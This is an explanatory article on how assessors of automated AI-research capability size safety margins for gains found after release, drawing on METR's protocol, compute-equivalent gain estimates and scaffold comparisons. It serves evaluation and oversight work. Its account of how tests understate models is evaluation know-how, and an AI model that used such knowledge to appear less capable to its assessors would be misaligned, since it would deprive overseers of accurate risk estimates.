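# Safety margins for capability gains found after release, in assessments of automated AI research

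## Why a score measured at release may understate a model

A capability assessment for automated AI research is a set of tests that estimates how much of the work of building AI systems a model could do without people. That work includes writing and debugging training code, running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Developers and outside evaluators usually run these tests shortly before a model's release. They single out this ability because a model that had it could speed up the development of its successors, perhaps so much that people couldn't check them in time.

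The assessor compares the result with an automated-research threshold, which is the level of ability to do AI research at which a developer or regulator requires stronger precautions, such as tighter security around the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets one such threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of overall progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

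A model that scores below the threshold at release may score higher later, as people find better prompts, build better software around it or train it further. An assessor can allow for this by requiring the measured score to be some distance below the threshold, called the safety margin. Evaluators disagree about how large the margin should be and whether a single fixed number makes sense.

### What a success shows and what a failure shows

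Suppose an evaluator asks a model to make a slow data-loading script run twice as fast without changing its output. A language model only produces text, so the evaluator puts it inside a scaffold (also called a harness), a program that gives the model tools and memory and lets it act in repeated steps. The model and the scaffold together make an agent. The agent succeeds in three of ten runs. The evaluator reads the logs and finds that the scaffold cuts off long error messages just before the line that identifies the fault, and that the agent often submits its work without running the script a final time. The evaluator raises the limit on message length and adds a sentence to the prompt asking for a final check. With the same model, the agent now succeeds in six of ten runs.

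The evaluator's repairs are a small example of elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, scaffolding or further training. The broader term post-training enhancement covers any technique that improves a model after its main training without repeating that training. If the best anyone could get from this model on this task were eight runs in ten, the elicitation gap would be five runs in ten for the first measurement and two for the second. An assessor can't calculate this gap on the day of the test, because nobody knows the best achievable score then. A test like this one, which changes the elicitation but not the model, is called a fixed-model comparison.

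A score is usually a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that completes a task legitimately can do the task, but a failure shows only that the model did not do it with the scaffold, prompt and budget used in the test. A score can be too high if the model memorised the solution from its training data, or if a bug in the scoring rewards a wrong answer.

Upper bounds on a model's capabilities are much harder to establish. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation nonprofit METR, told Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that the field had no good evidence for them. She would be reassured if a model could not learn a skill that a task clearly requires, such as recognising that a strategy is failing, even from training examples made for the purpose. But in most cases, she said, a model given a reasonably large set of such examples does about as well as people do.

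In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability, but the tasks were too easy to provide one. METR still judged the model likely unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D" on frontier projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on trends from earlier models, a little information from Anthropic, and specific weaknesses it had seen, such as poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

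Scores in this field are often given as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. Researchers time human experts on a collection of tasks, run the agent on the same tasks, fit a curve of success against human time and find where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent runs. Success also varies between tasks of the same length, so the model doesn't have a 50% chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

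Margins based on time horizons need care for two reasons. First, estimates of the longest horizons are noisy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Second, the same tenfold increase can be harder to achieve from a longer starting horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A margin of "ten times the horizon" would therefore provide different amounts of safety at different points on the scale.

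### Shortfall on the day and gains made later

A margin may have to cover both a test-day shortfall and later gains. The shortfall is ability that testers could have brought out with existing methods but didn't, as in the example of the truncated error message. Later gains come from methods that nobody had at the time of the test. Careful testing can shrink the shortfall, but it can't remove later gains, which an assessor has to forecast.

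METR made this distinction in its March 2024 example protocol, when discussing how much elicitation is enough. It wrote that if a developer's team works for a month and cannot get much more out of a model, this is "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have been unlucky and missed a simple trick, which is a shortfall, or general progress in building agents may later make easy what now takes great effort.

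Testers can sometimes simulate a later gain during the test. Barnes described to Filan how her team did this when it examined GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The model handled web pages badly, but the team was confident that better browsing tools would soon exist, so a person stood in for the tool, describing pages and clicking buttons when the model asked. This let the team see whether the model could finish the task once browsing was no longer a problem. It mostly failed at the next difficulty. This method works only for improvements that testers can already imagine.

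How much to allow for later gains depends on who will have the model, and for how long.

The developer's staff have the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. They can train it further, build private tools for it and run it on a great deal of hardware, from before release until a successor replaces it. They are probably the most important group for automated AI research, since they also have the research code and chips it requires.

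Paying users usually cannot alter a model's weights, but they can write prompts and scaffolds. There are a great many of these users, and they can keep trying new ones until the developer withdraws the model. In the elicitation guidelines that accompany its protocol, METR warned that it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve across a wide deployment.

If a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them, anyone who holds them can do whatever the developer's staff can do, within a smaller budget. They can keep finding gains indefinitely, because nobody can recall a copied file. An assessor who plans to test again in six months, with the weights secure, needs a margin for six months of gains. Before a developer publishes weights, the assessor has to consider everything people might do with them for years.

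According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's AI Code of Practice requires its signatories to use elicitation that matches both the capabilities of those who might misuse the model and the model's expected use.

### METR's example protocol

The 2024 protocol shows where a safety margin enters an assessment. METR wrote it for risks from autonomous AI systems in general, with AI research as one of the most worrying cases, and offered it as a conservative early warning that others could improve. It was meant for a small team to carry out in about a month, for a few million dollars at most.

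The testers begin with practice tasks, called a dev set, and improve the prompts, the scaffold and, where they can, the model's training until the agent does well on them. Then they run the agent on held-out tasks, the test set. This keeps them from mistaking a trick that fits a few familiar tasks for general ability. METR recommended budgeting at least twice the cost of a person's labour for each task, and doing several runs, since results vary a good deal between identical attempts. Testers who want to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold should keep running until the whole 95% interval lies below it, or else treat the model as above it. More runs narrow the interval but don't reduce the elicitation gap, because every run uses the same scaffold and has the same faults.

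Next comes the score. METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person, with level *n* running from 4ⁿ to 4ⁿ⁺¹ minutes. Testers average the success rates within each level and add up the averages to get a total, L. They then convert it into hours:

H = 4^L / 60

One of METR's illustrative profiles runs as follows.

| Level | Human time | Success rate | Running total |
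|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 0.94 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 0.80 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 0.50 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 0.10 | 3.34 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0 | 3.34 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0 | 3.34 |

L is 3.34, and 4 to the power 3.34 is about 102 minutes, so H is about 1.7 hours. An agent that passed everything in levels 0 to 2 and failed everything above would have L = 3 and H = 64 minutes, which is exactly where level 3 begins. For more mixed results, H is the task length at which failures on shorter tasks balance successes on longer ones. H is a forerunner of the 50% time horizon and gives similar answers for ordinary profiles (the agent in the table succeeds half the time on tasks of one to four hours), but it is calculated differently. It is unreliable for unusual profiles. METR included one with middling success on tasks of a few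 minutes and 20% success on month-long ones, and told testers to treat its score of 2.8 hours as misleading.

Testers add the margin in the next step, when they adjust the score for what could happen between the test and the end of the period they are worried about. METR tied the adjustment to the action the developer is considering. A developer that wants to publish the weights must allow for further training by other people, and one that wants to build a larger version must allow for growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. METR gave no general figure but pointed to rough estimates from its own experiments with GPT-4.

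In a hypothetical case, better elicitation would raise the agent in the table from 0.5 to 0.8 at level 3 and from 0.1 to 0.3 at level 4. That would add half a level to L, which always doubles H, in this case to 3.4 hours. With a threshold of 4 hours, the model would still barely pass. If the testers had expected a gain of a full level, H would be 6.8 hours, and the same test results would require stronger precautions.

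Last, the testers compare the adjusted score with the threshold. To set a threshold, a developer must decide how much risk is acceptable and estimate how likely an agent with a given score is to cause a catastrophe. METR said it could not yet defend a full set of thresholds, but it offered one "very conservative" bound. If H was below one hour, holding the model, using it, deploying it or scaling it up by a factor of four seemed unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. The agent in the table would already fail to meet that bound.

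The one-hour figure was a judgment based on the models and knowledge of 2024, and leading models now far exceed it. In March 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. By then the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. These figures are 50% horizons, not values of H, but they are so far above one hour that the difference hardly matters. Passing one hour does not make a model dangerous, but an assessor can no longer clear the model by this argument and has to defend a higher threshold, where an error in the adjustment has worse consequences.

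Long horizons are also harder to interpret. All the tasks in METR's suite are self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts for months involves other people (METR, 2026). A horizon of months would therefore not by itself show that a model could run a research programme.

### Spurious failures and real limits

Testers cannot try every possible enhancement, so under METR's guidelines they do basic elicitation and then sort the remaining failures by how easy they would be to fix.

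Spurious failures have little to do with ability. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, the model may refuse on ethical grounds, or the agent may submit its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. Testers correct these even on the held-out tasks, by fixing the fault and rerunning the task, patching the error and letting the agent continue, or counting the run as a success. Real failures have no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea or loses track of something from earlier in a long job. Testers try to fix these on the practice tasks but don't correct any that remain on the held-out tasks. METR also allowed for tradeoffs, where a fix for one task causes trouble on another. An agent that checks every step carefully, for instance, may run out of budget. Testers may patch a tradeoff as if it were spurious, or reduce it as much as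 they can on the practice tasks and leave the rest uncorrected.

A model's bad habit counts as spurious only if it consistently errs in the same direction and an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it. For example, a little training would probably fix a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are. But a model that underestimates the difficulty of some tasks and overestimates that of others has poor judgment, which is a real limit.

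Sorting failures in this way lets testers estimate what moderate further effort would achieve without making all of that effort. It replaces part of the safety margin with a direct correction to the score. However, METR's *Resources*, an overview of the 2024 material, says the method overestimates a model if testers dismiss real failures as spurious, and underestimates it if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a distinct failure. The method would miss, for example, the gain from a technique that slightly improved the model's reasoning on every task. METR also said that it had not yet run a full evaluation under these guidelines or confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as described.

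To measure time horizons, METR still chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small dev set, then runs each task in the test set six times. The whole process typically takes one to two weeks or somewhat longer, so elicitation gets less than the month METR had assumed when it judged how much it could conclude from failing to find gains.

In 2024, METR's criterion for when testers could stop trying to improve a model's score was whether another team could quickly and predictably raise it on the held-out tasks. The word "predictably" matters because METR accepted that if another team tried a hundred strategies, one might bring a large gain within a week, and it did not ask testers to rule that out. They had to declare only that they knew of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. For the safety margin, they had to declare separately that the abilities they projected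 after more elicitation, scaling or time would not fall significantly short of the true ones. METR wanted both declarations checked afterwards, by having a second team try to beat the score and by comparing the projection with what agents built on the model eventually did.

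## The case for a large margin: cheap enhancements worth several times the training compute

METR's 2024 protocol left the size of the adjustment for later gains to the testers' judgment. Some researchers think the adjustment should be large. Improving a finished model costs far less than training a new one, thousands of people can try, and nobody can predict what they will find. Gains from different techniques may also add up, and a developer can't recall published weights.

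Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, make a recent version of this case in *Position*. They call improvements that don't come from a better base model "non-model gains". People can get them by letting a model compute for longer before it answers, by building systems such as scaffolds around it, or by combining it with things its developer doesn't have, such as classified data. A complicated scaffold takes skill and computing power to develop, but once someone publishes the recipe, anyone can copy it. With one method of running a model for longer, a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Goemans and colleagues also think scaffold gains are harder to forecast than gains from longer computation, where performance tends to follow a measurable trend.

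They do not derive a margin from this, but ask developers to keep monitoring released models and to improve their forecasting. They also consider the objection that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. They grant that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, but answer that as enhancements spread, more people can reach dangerous abilities, even if the upper limit does not rise. That answer works better for misuse than for automated AI research. Few organisations have enough chips to run an automated research programme, and most of those already have access to the best models, so the upper limit is what matters for them.

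### Measuring gains in training compute

Much of the evidence on the size of these gains comes from December 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed published techniques and sorted them into five kinds:

- **Tools:** teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine or a web browser.
- **Prompting:** changing the input text, for example by adding solved examples or asking the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting).
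- **Scaffolding:** building agents, or passing information between copies of the model.
- **Solution choice:** generating many answers and picking one, by majority vote or with a second model that grades them.
- **Data:** producing better material for fine-tuning, which is a short further round of training.

These techniques raise scores on different tests, so Davidson and colleagues needed a common unit. They chose the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an enhancement. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on some test, and the enhancement raises its score to p*. If a model without the enhancement would need compute C′ to reach p*, then

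CEG = C′ / C

Ideally, researchers would train plain models of several sizes and read C′ off the curve. Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running their own experiments. In most cases they looked for a small enhanced model that outscored a larger plain one, preferably from the same family. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the CEG. Where a paper reported at least three sizes, they could instead fit a curve of score against the logarithm of compute. If several pairs on one benchmark qualified, they usually kept the highest CEG. That is reasonable if an enhancement helps models of every size equally, but otherwise it selects the size at which the enhancement helped most.

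Most of the techniques had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Epoch AI's summary under the same title reports gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute for less than 1% of the cost. The 1% figure excludes human labour and the cost of running the enhanced model. Many of the techniques add nothing to the running cost, but some multiply it by 100 or more.

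### One estimate in detail

The survey's best-known agent estimate is for LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), a scaffold in which the model writes code, tests it, reflects on failures and explores several approaches as branches of a tree. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with basic prompting. Common estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 10 times GPT-3.5's 2 × 10²⁴, so the CEG is more than 10.

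All the inputs are uncertain. OpenAI had not disclosed either compute figure. GPT-4's score on HumanEval also depends on who ran the test. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, lists four papers with results from 67% to 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, so there would be no lower bound if the highest of those results were used. LATS also takes much more compute to run. Davidson and colleagues estimated that it uses 80 times the usual amount, because it tries five candidates at each of eight levels and calls the model twice for each. LATS's developers told Lifland and colleagues that the true figure was about 168 times.

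For the same scaffold on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, Davidson and colleagues estimated a CEG of about 400. LATS had added 39 points over an earlier agent, while the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a tenfold increase in compute, had added 15, which gives 10^(39/15) ≈ 400. Because the line was fitted to only two models, the estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the gap between the models had been 20 points, the estimate would have been about 90.

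The survey's other numerical estimates for coding have different weaknesses.

| Technique | CEG | Running cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS agent, short programming problems | over 10 | about 80 times | both training budgets are guesses |
| AlphaCode's fine-tuning and selection methods, contest problems | about 6 | under 2 times | very small models that solved few problems |
| AlphaCode with 1,000 times as many attempts | over 100 | 1,000 times | needs tests that filter the attempts automatically |
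| Fine-tuning on puzzles the model wrote itself | over 22 | unchanged | counts a success if any of 100 attempts is right |

The estimate for AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, is the cleanest of these because the models come from one family. It also shows that a large compute multiplier may correspond to a smaller gain in success than an assessor might expect. The enhancements were together worth six times the training compute, and they raised the share of problems the 1-billion-parameter model solved from 6.7% to 12.2%.

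None of the four estimates is for AI research. The survey describes an agent study that includes one AI research task, fine-tuning a model to handle longer inputs, but gives no CEG for it. A language model of any size can't do an agent's job without a scaffold, so the scaffold's CEG has no meaningful value. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no estimate for most of the scaffolds they surveyed.

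Davidson and colleagues also found that one of their own figures was much too high for other models. They had estimated a CEG of at least 9 for chain-of-thought prompting on many benchmarks, using data from Google's PaLM models. The largest PaLM model had been trained on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it is and so inflated the CEG. When they repeated the calculation with newer models, seven of eight tests gave values between 1.2 and 2, and the eighth gave no usable value. The newer tests also involved less mathematics, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

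Davidson and colleagues put little weight on any single estimate, but thought the estimates together showed the typical size of a gain. They recommended a safety buffer, under which a developer takes protective measures before a model reaches a level of capability that worries the developer. The developer could count a task as passed at a low success rate, such as the 10% in Anthropic's 2023 policy. A single enhancement with a CEG of 10 would exceed the sixfold buffer in effective compute that Anthropic adopted that year. Davidson and colleagues added that a developer might need a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use the model and can cut off risky enhancements.

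### A forecast of gains over time

An assessor can't tell from a list of past gains how much to allow for the next year. In March 2024, Lifland and colleagues tried to turn the survey into a rate, as background for risk assessments at SaferAI. They had in mind models with published or stolen weights.

They first adjusted each CEG to an "average task". If an enhancement helped with only one of five broad kinds of task, they counted roughly a fifth of its gain. A web-browsing tool had a CEG of about 20 on question answering and helped a little with other tasks, so they adjusted its CEG to 8. Then they combined techniques within each of the five categories of enhancement. Because similar techniques overlap, they raised the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the larger one. For prompting, solved examples had a CEG of 26 and chain-of-thought had one of about 3. With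 a power of 0.5, the combined CEG was 26 × 3^0.5 ≈ 45.

To combine the categories, they ranked the totals from largest (C₀) to smallest (C₄) and discounted each more heavily than the one before:

Total CEG = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.1296

By late 2023, the totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula raises each total to an exponent 0.6 times the previous one, then multiplies the results. This gives about 45,000, compared with more than 800 million without the discount. The result depends heavily on the constant of 0.6, which Lifland and colleagues chose largely by intuition. A constant of 0.3 gives about 1,200 and one of 0.8 gives about 2.4 million.

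They plotted the total over time and found that it grew about tenfold a year. Constants between 0.3 and 0.8 gave rates from about 4 to 40 times a year. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously and warned that the work contained "a lot of (not always well-justified) guess-work". They had almost no data on how enhancements combine, and the one direct example, LATS with an earlier agent technique called ReAct, combined better than they had expected. Running costs had also risen over the period, so part of the trend reflects higher spending. Their definition allowed enhancements to raise running costs up to 100 times, but two of the techniques they counted, LATS and answer-grading, exceeded that limit.

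The most serious problem for a safety margin is that the trend combines techniques that researchers tested on different models, instead of following one model as people improve it. Lifland and colleagues expected diminishing returns for a single model, and perhaps a ceiling. They thought it practically impossible to enhance GPT-2 enough to match GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would keep its gain on that task below a factor of 10,000. Their total of 45,000 is above that limit, so it probably overstates the gain possible for a single old model on such a task. They recommended experiments that keep the model fixed, and suggested that future work mostly drop compute-equivalent gain (CEG) and forecast test performance directly.

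### What has changed since 2023

Developers now build many of the surveyed techniques into their models. A current model reasons step by step, follows instructions and uses tools at release, so its test score already includes those gains. Adding another factor of 5 to 20 for them would count them twice. The 2023 figures can still support a large margin, but only if people keep finding new techniques that help about as much.

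An assessor who allowed only for known techniques in early 2024 would have missed the gain from reasoning training. Late that year, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the earlier GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training compute to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions. Estimates for other tests and models centre on about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. For the Claude models, roughly half the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer.

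But reasoning training required access to the weights, so outsiders without them could not apply it to a finished model. On Epoch AI's estimate, it also probably increased compute by up to 20%. The compute required has since grown: Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training for GPT-5. The largest gains no longer come at "less than 1% of the cost", at least when a developer makes them for the first time.

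Later work also casts doubt on whether a CEG measured on one size of model applies to another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the CEG as a function of training compute. In one of its comparisons, reported in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, replacing an older network design with the transformer was worth 6.3 times the training compute at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. That comparison concerns training methods, but the gains from enhancements also vary with scale. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helps large models more than small ones, while OpenAI has said that GPT-4 gained less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 did. Estimates from the small models of 2022 could therefore be too high or too low for a 2026 model.

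The tenfold yearly rate looks too high. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements add a factor of 3 a year. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts overall AI progress at about 15 times more effective compute a year. If people could improve a fixed model tenfold a year, it would gain about ten months' worth of overall progress each year. It would stay close to the frontier for years, and developers would have little reason to pay for new base models. At a factor of 3, it would gain about five months' worth. Both conversions are rough. Epoch AI's best guess for yearly progress in software alone is a factor of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and it considers the data on post-training the worst.

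### The overhang argument

In 2025, some writers on AI safety argued for a large margin without relying on these multipliers. They held that released models contain an "overhang" of ability that nobody has yet brought out, because developers race to build the next model and spend comparatively little time on the current one, which is out of date within months. Researchers got much more out of older systems such as BERT, a language model from 2018, by working with them for years, and no recent model has had the same attention. If they are right, a model may be well past a danger threshold by the time a test first shows it crossing. Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, applied the idea to hacking, describing capabilities that "continue to reveal themselves upon elicitation".

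On this argument, a few weeks of testing might miss a lot. The margin would be especially important during a pause on training new models, because researchers would turn back to the models they had and might find, in a few years, enhancements they would otherwise have skipped.

The argument's weakness is that it provides no estimate of the overhang's size. Suppose someone claims that a strong team, with four years and a tenth of the original training compute, could make a current model automate nearly all AI research. No short test could refute this, because tests don't give upper bounds on what a model can do, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) also argue. But the same reasoning would support a margin of 10, 1,000 or any other number, and an assessor who accepted it without limit could never clear a model. Critics reply that assessors can bound the headroom by looking at tasks on which developers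 have already trained their models hard, such as coding. Coding is valuable both commercially and for the developers' own research, so a large neglected ability is less likely there than in some obscure skill.

### From average gains to research tasks

Even a reliable average across benchmarks would not measure the gain on AI research, because gains vary by task. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use several tools, had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 20 on factual and mathematical questions but showed no significant gain in translation. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well.

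The gain on research probably depends most on how much time and compute it takes to check an answer. LATS and AlphaCode make many attempts and use tests to find the good ones. That suits the engineering part of AI research, where a program can measure within minutes whether a script runs faster. It works badly for other parts, such as developing new training methods. If one try at a new method takes 8 hours on a graphics processor, 80 tries take 640 hours, and a small experiment may not show whether the method works at full scale. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) finds that the usual scores, from one model and one run, greatly understate what people could get by sampling several answers from several models. However, it assumes that the best answer is always selected, and a researcher with an open question has no answer key to identify it.

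Reasoning training shows the same pattern. Epoch AI found that it improved results on about 90% of the benchmarks examined. The gains were largest in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can verify the result, and small on tests of creative writing and of identifying where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI also cautions that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check. The average gain across benchmarks may therefore be about right as an estimate for research engineering but too high for choosing which experiments to run.

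Long tasks can have the opposite effect, because small improvements at each step multiply. An agent that completes each step of a ten-step research job 90% of the time finishes the whole job in 35% of attempts. An enhancement that raises every step to 95% increases the completion rate to 60%, a much bigger change than a test of single steps would suggest. If it helps with only five of the steps, the rate rises to 46%. A general improvement in reliability could therefore matter more for research than its benchmark score implies, while a narrow one matters less.

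Redwood Research suggests, with very wide uncertainty, that each tenfold increase in effective compute moves an AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations among the people in a profession, and also makes it somewhat faster and cheaper to run. A CEG of 5 would then be worth about 0.8 standard deviations, and a CEG of 20 about 1.6, enough to move a model from the median of a profession to about the 94th percentile. For research ability, these figures are closer to high estimates than central ones. The conversion is based partly on school exams and programming contests, and it assumes more training compute, which improves a model at almost everything, while an enhancement with the same CEG on one benchmark may improve little else.

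## The case for a small margin: little left to gain once a model is well trained as an agent

Some evaluators conclude that others have little left to gain, because developers now build many of the techniques in the 2023 survey into their models. Before release, developers give a model tools, let it attempt large numbers of tasks and reinforce the runs that succeed. In 2023, models needed scaffolds that prompted them to plan, check their work and try again after an error. A model that learned these habits in training follows them unprompted, so an elaborate scaffold adds little to a simple one. An assessor would then need only a small margin for better prompts and scaffolds.

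Proponents of a small margin accept that training a model as an agent can improve it enormously, so they would apply the margin only after that training. This margin would be too small if a developer published the model's weights before then, because other people could do the training themselves.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* to help users of its example protocol choose a margin. To measure both effects, METR followed one base model, GPT-4, through OpenAI's post-training and then through METR's own attempts to build a better agent. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably came from a different base model.

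For the first part, METR put three versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold: the base model, the original March 2023 release and the June 2023 update. The scaffold had a short prompt and could run Bash commands and Python code. The base model's prompt also included an example of an agent at work.

For the second part, METR kept the June model and improved the scaffold in three steps. A "chat" scaffold used OpenAI's message format and built-in tool calling. An "all tools" scaffold added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and reading images, and made the agent more robust. In the last scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model chose among them. METR had made the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

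The agents attempted 195 tasks in 12 families. Question answering and reasoning made up about 61% of the weight, coding and computer administration 36%, and cybersecurity 2%. The only machine learning task, fine-tuning an image classifier to recognise food, made up 1%. Going from always failing this task to always passing it would have raised an agent's total score by about one percentage point, so the experiment barely tests AI research.

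Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. METR intended this limit to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need, and the agents' scores had levelled off by that point.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base model, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 model, basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 model, all tools and reward model | 38% ± 6 |

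OpenAI's post-training therefore produced about three-quarters of the total gain. It helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

The gain was not statistically significant, but it could still be above zero. If the two error ranges were independent, the data would be compatible with anything from no gain to about 16 points. The agents attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would be more accurate and might give a narrower range. An increase from 30% to 46% would matter a good deal to an assessor whose model was close to a threshold.

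METR gave several reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks that it expected to separate these agents, and it kept some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had completed at least one of their tasks. This could exaggerate differences between agents of about that ability. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. With more work, the base model would probably have scored above 5%, and the gain from OpenAI's post-training would have appeared smaller.

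Other weaknesses could make the estimates too low. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed training on examples but not reinforcement learning, and which probably adjusted only a small part of the model. METR also did not try some obvious methods, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. Dangerous abilities might be further from what OpenAI had already optimised, which would leave more easy gains. METR had also developed its techniques for GPT-4, then mostly reused them for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the weaker model would have done better with scaffolds designed for it, the gap between the two models was smaller than measured, and the gains from elicitation were larger relative to that gap.

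METR tentatively concluded that a model already competently trained as an agent can't easily be improved dramatically, though it still expected "substantial headroom to remain". The comparison also showed that testers can easily underestimate a model by using a weaker scaffold. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

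All the techniques in this experiment predate reasoning training. The result supports a small margin for what a capable outside team could do with the methods available at the time, but it is not evidence about later gains.

### Developers' scaffolds against METR's

METR has mostly measured its time horizons with two general-purpose scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before every action, several copies propose actions, and others rate them. Many programmers use models through Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, which have had far more development work than either scaffold. If those products get much more out of a model, METR's horizons are too short.

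In February 2026, METR published results from its researcher Nikola Jurkovic, who measured the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and of GPT-5 in Codex. Jurkovic compared these with METR's earlier measurements, which used the general-purpose scaffold that seemed to suit each model better, ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5.

Codex is a simple loop, like ReAct, but has a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start extra copies of the model to search code or plan. Both have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds and tell the model to keep a to-do list. Jurkovic added messages about how many tokens remained, read transcripts of tasks where Codex or Claude Code did much worse than METR's scaffold, and corrected the score where the grading code had rejected a right answer because of a stray space or line break.

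Jurkovic compared the horizons using a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and repeats the calculation on each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what we would expect if the two scaffolds were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Codex was worse, but the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

A product such as Claude Code might need more tokens than a simple scaffold to perform at its best. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising somewhat near the limit of 8 million tokens, so METR measured it again with 32 million and found that the time horizon barely changed.

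Some behavior in the transcripts may explain why the products did no better. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although no user was there. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its own plan to the end, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. In one task that allowed only a few queries to a function, it used most of them in an automated script and forgot to print the results. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively and often check the work, whereas its tests run with nobody present.

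Some of these failures would be easy to fix. METR thought a few extra instructions, such as not to give up early, might improve the products moderately. The comparison tested the products roughly as they come, and a team that adapted them to long unattended jobs could do better. The tie between the two scaffolds shows that METR was not missing a large gain available to anyone who installed Claude Code, but it does not show that either scaffold is close to the best possible.

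The other main limitation is that Jurkovic tested ordinary GPT-5, not the special version OpenAI makes for Codex. METR doubted that the special version would more than double the horizon. An earlier test of a Codex model supports this. In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold and less than an hour in Codex. The two task sets were not identical, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but there was no sign of a hidden advantage for Codex. OpenAI also assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, though METR did not verify this independently.

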